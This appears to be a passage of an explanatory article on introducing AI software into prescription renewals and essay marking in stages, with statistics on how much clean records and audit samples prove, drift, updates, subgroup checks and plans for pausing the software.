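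The policy office says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do serious harm that is hard to undo, but it has set no permanent limit. Margaret Woolley Busse, head of Utah's commerce department, says in FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) that officials don't yet know which clinical decisions AI should never make.

### How much a clean record proves

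Suppose Nolla's app gets through its first 100 patients without a serious mistake. Its true error rate could still be well above zero. If the app makes a serious mistake with probability *p* in each case, the chance that it makes none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. For all but small samples, it is close to

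3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases without a serious mistake | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even if reviewers find no serious mistakes in 500 cases, the app could still be making 60 in every 10,000 cases. That rate may be acceptable for acne cream, but probably not for drugs that prevent strokes. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious mistake and that later patients resemble the first ones. People who try a new app in its first month may be younger and healthier than those who come later.

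Nolla's condition on hard stops is weaker than it looks, because only patients with a hard stop provide evidence about it. If 10 of the first 100 patients had one and the app caught all ten, the 95% upper bound on its chance of missing the next one would be 26%. (This uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/10), because the rule of three is too rough for ten patients.) An app that missed one hard stop in 20 would still have a 60% chance of catching all ten.

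To bring the bound down to 1%, the app would need to catch about 300 hard stops in a row. If one patient in ten has a hard stop, that means treating 3,000 patients, six times as many as Nolla's first two stages cover. The company could reach that number of hard stops much sooner by testing the app on several hundred invented patients, including pregnant women who mention the pregnancy only in passing and 17-year-olds who enter the wrong birth date. Invented patients can test only the problems their authors thought of, so doctors would still need to review real cases.

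The 95% agreement condition is also imprecise with 100 cases. Software with a true agreement rate of 90% would meet it by luck about 6% of the time, while software with a true rate of 96%, roughly what Nolla reports from earlier use, would miss it about 21% of the time. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of mistake. The state could also allow a second trial after a narrow failure, but if it allows many, weak software will eventually pass.

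### Checking a sample

In the last stage, doctors may review as few as one case in ten. Suppose the software makes five errors in a month. Doctors who review a random 10% of cases have a 41% chance of catching at least one error (1 − 0.9⁵). If they review 5%, the lowest share that Doctronic's agreement allows, the chance is 23%.

Reviewers also miss some of the errors in the cases they check. If they recognise 60%, the 10% audit's chance of catching at least one falls from 41% to 27%. Over three months at the same rate, even with perfect reviewers, the audit has a 79% chance of catching at least one of 15 errors, but by then 15 patients have received a wrong prescription.

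A clinic can find more errors with the same number of reviews by checking risky cases more often. Suppose it handles 1,000 prescription renewals a month, 50 of them for blood thinners, and doctors review 100. They could review all 50 blood thinner renewals and a random 50 of the rest. If there are five errors and three involve blood thinners, doctors will see all three. The clinic still needs the random reviews because it may be wrong about where the errors are.

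Audits shouldn't be the only source of information, because reviewers can miss problems that come to light when a pharmacist sends back a renewal, a patient asks for a doctor halfway through, or a patient is unexpectedly admitted to hospital. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to track returned renewals and requests for a doctor, and to report any harm it learns of. A clinic could also check the hospital records of patients whose drugs the software renewed, since the patient and the hospital may not think to tell the company about an admission.

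### Drift, updates and small groups

Software can pass all these tests and later become less accurate because the data it receives changes. A laboratory may start reporting results in different units, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a clinic may begin to treat older patients. Researchers call these changes drift. Drift doesn't always cause errors, but it is a reason to test the software again.

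Updates carry a different risk, because a vendor that replaces the model to fix one weakness may introduce another. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change an accepted system without the scrutiny the original received.

Researchers at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden published a framework called AEGIS in October 2026 to address both problems. Newsbeast reports that AEGIS gives one of four verdicts on a new version of a model: approve it, approve it with conditions, send it for clinical review, or reject it. A separate alarm warns when the version already in use needs attention. The researchers tried AEGIS on a model that detects sepsis, using past intensive care records, and on one that outlines brain tumours in scans. The tests produced all four verdicts, which shows the procedure can run but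 not that it would protect patients in a working hospital.

The separate alarm is useful because rejecting an update doesn't make the old version safe. If a hospital's new scanner has made the current model unreliable and the update fails its test, neither version should be deciding cases, and people have to take over. AEGIS supports such decisions, but the manufacturer and regulators still make them.

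A clinic can apply the same idea with fewer resources. Before release, it can test every new version on its invented hard stops and a few hundred past cases with agreed answers. After a major update, doctors could temporarily go back to approving renewals in advance. The contract must require the vendor to announce changes, since a clinic can't test an update it doesn't know about. The clinic may not even know that a product contains AI. Newsbeast describes a study that found documented AI functions in 386 software products in the EU's device database, only 28 of which could be identified from the database itself.

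Average results can also hide failures in a small group. In an invented example, doctors agree with the software on 96% of renewals for 950 English-speaking patients and 80% for 50 Spanish-speaking patients. Overall agreement is 95.2%, enough to pass a 95% test, even though doctors disagree with the software on one in five renewals for Spanish-speaking patients. Nolla's app would need separate results for different skin tones, because redness is harder to see on darker skin.

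Small groups also produce little evidence. If the software makes no serious errors with 30 patients from one group, its error rate for them could still be almost 10%. The clinic could keep requiring a doctor's approval for that group after dropping it for others, provided those patients don't have to wait much longer for their tablets. It could also audit more of their cases.

### Pausing the system and taking the work back

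Utah requires its acne and pelvic floor pilots to report a severe injury, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The report triggers an immediate pause, and doctors go back to reviewing every case. Setting this rule in advance is sensible because a company losing money each hour, or an official who promoted the pilot, will be tempted to wait for more evidence.

Less dramatic problems need a threshold. A hypothetical clinic might use these:

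| What happens | What the clinic does |
|---|---|
| The software misses a real hard stop | Doctors approve every renewal until someone finds the cause |
| Doctors find five or more errors in a monthly sample of 50 | Doctors approve every renewal for the drugs involved |
| Laboratory results stop arriving | The software passes on every case that depends on them |
| The vendor changes the model without notice | The clinic returns to the previous version or switches the software off |

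The second threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If the software's normal error rate is 4%, chance alone will produce five or more errors in about one month in 20, so the clinic can expect a false alarm every year or two. If the rate triples to 12%, the clinic will reach the threshold in about 73% of months. A threshold of three errors would catch the increase sooner but interrupt the service much more often.

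When a clinic pauses the software that renews its prescriptions, doctors have to take over the work. If the clinic renews 1,000 prescriptions a week and a doctor needs two minutes for each, that adds about 33 hours of work a week. If the doctors can spare only five hours a week, the clinic will fall further behind every day, and patients will start to run out of tablets. Its managers will then be under pressure to switch the software back on before anyone has fixed it.

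Pharmacists could cover some refills during a pause. Like California, Utah lets them refill a non-controlled drug on their own in an emergency, for either 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. A clinic could send patients to pharmacists and use its doctors' time for blood thinners and other risky drugs. It could also arrange in advance for temporary doctors, and keep its own doctors in practice by having them handle some renewals unaided.

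The clinic should practice pausing the software before it needs to. Switching it off for one quiet morning might show that two doctors no longer have access to the prescribing system, or that nobody can list the requests still in progress. It would also show whether 33 hours is a realistic estimate.

### An illustration with essay marking

A school could hand over essay marking in similar stages. The plan below is an invented example for an English department with five teachers and 600 essays a term.

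| Stage | Who sets the mark | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Old essays | Nobody's mark changes; the software marks 300 essays that two teachers have already marked separately | It agrees with each teacher about as often as they agree with each other |
| Comparison | The teacher marks each essay first, then sees the software's mark | Results hold up for a term, including for pupils who are still learning English |
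| Confirmation | The software proposes a mark, and the teacher confirms or changes it before the pupil sees it | Teachers catch most of the wrong marks that the department has planted |
| Release | The software marks the clearer essays; teachers mark the borderline ones and a random tenth of the rest | None; the department reviews the arrangement every summer |

At the last stage, teachers would still have a week to object to any mark before pupils saw it, because the random tenth wouldn't be enough on its own. A fault as rare as the one in Massachusetts would affect roughly one of the department's 600 essays, and a 10% sample would have only a one-in-ten chance of including that essay. A teacher who knows the pupil is more likely to find the fault, as in Massachusetts. When one school reports a fault, the vendor should also have to tell all the others, because no single school has enough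 essays to find rare errors reliably.

The plan's most important hard stop is an essay that suggests a pupil is in danger. The department could test the software on 20 invented essays of this kind, but even if it caught them all, it might still miss as many as one in seven in real use. Teachers should keep reading all personal writing and let the software mark only essays about set books, where such signs are probably rarer. The software would still have to pass any essay with these signs to a teacher.

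The department should change stages only between school years, so that a pupil's autumn and spring marks come from the same arrangement. It should also plan for a failure just before reports are due. Marking 600 essays at ten minutes each takes 100 hours, or 20 hours for each teacher. If the teachers couldn't find that time, the school would have to accept late reports or leave the essay out of the grade. It should tell families which option it would choose before the software releases its first mark.
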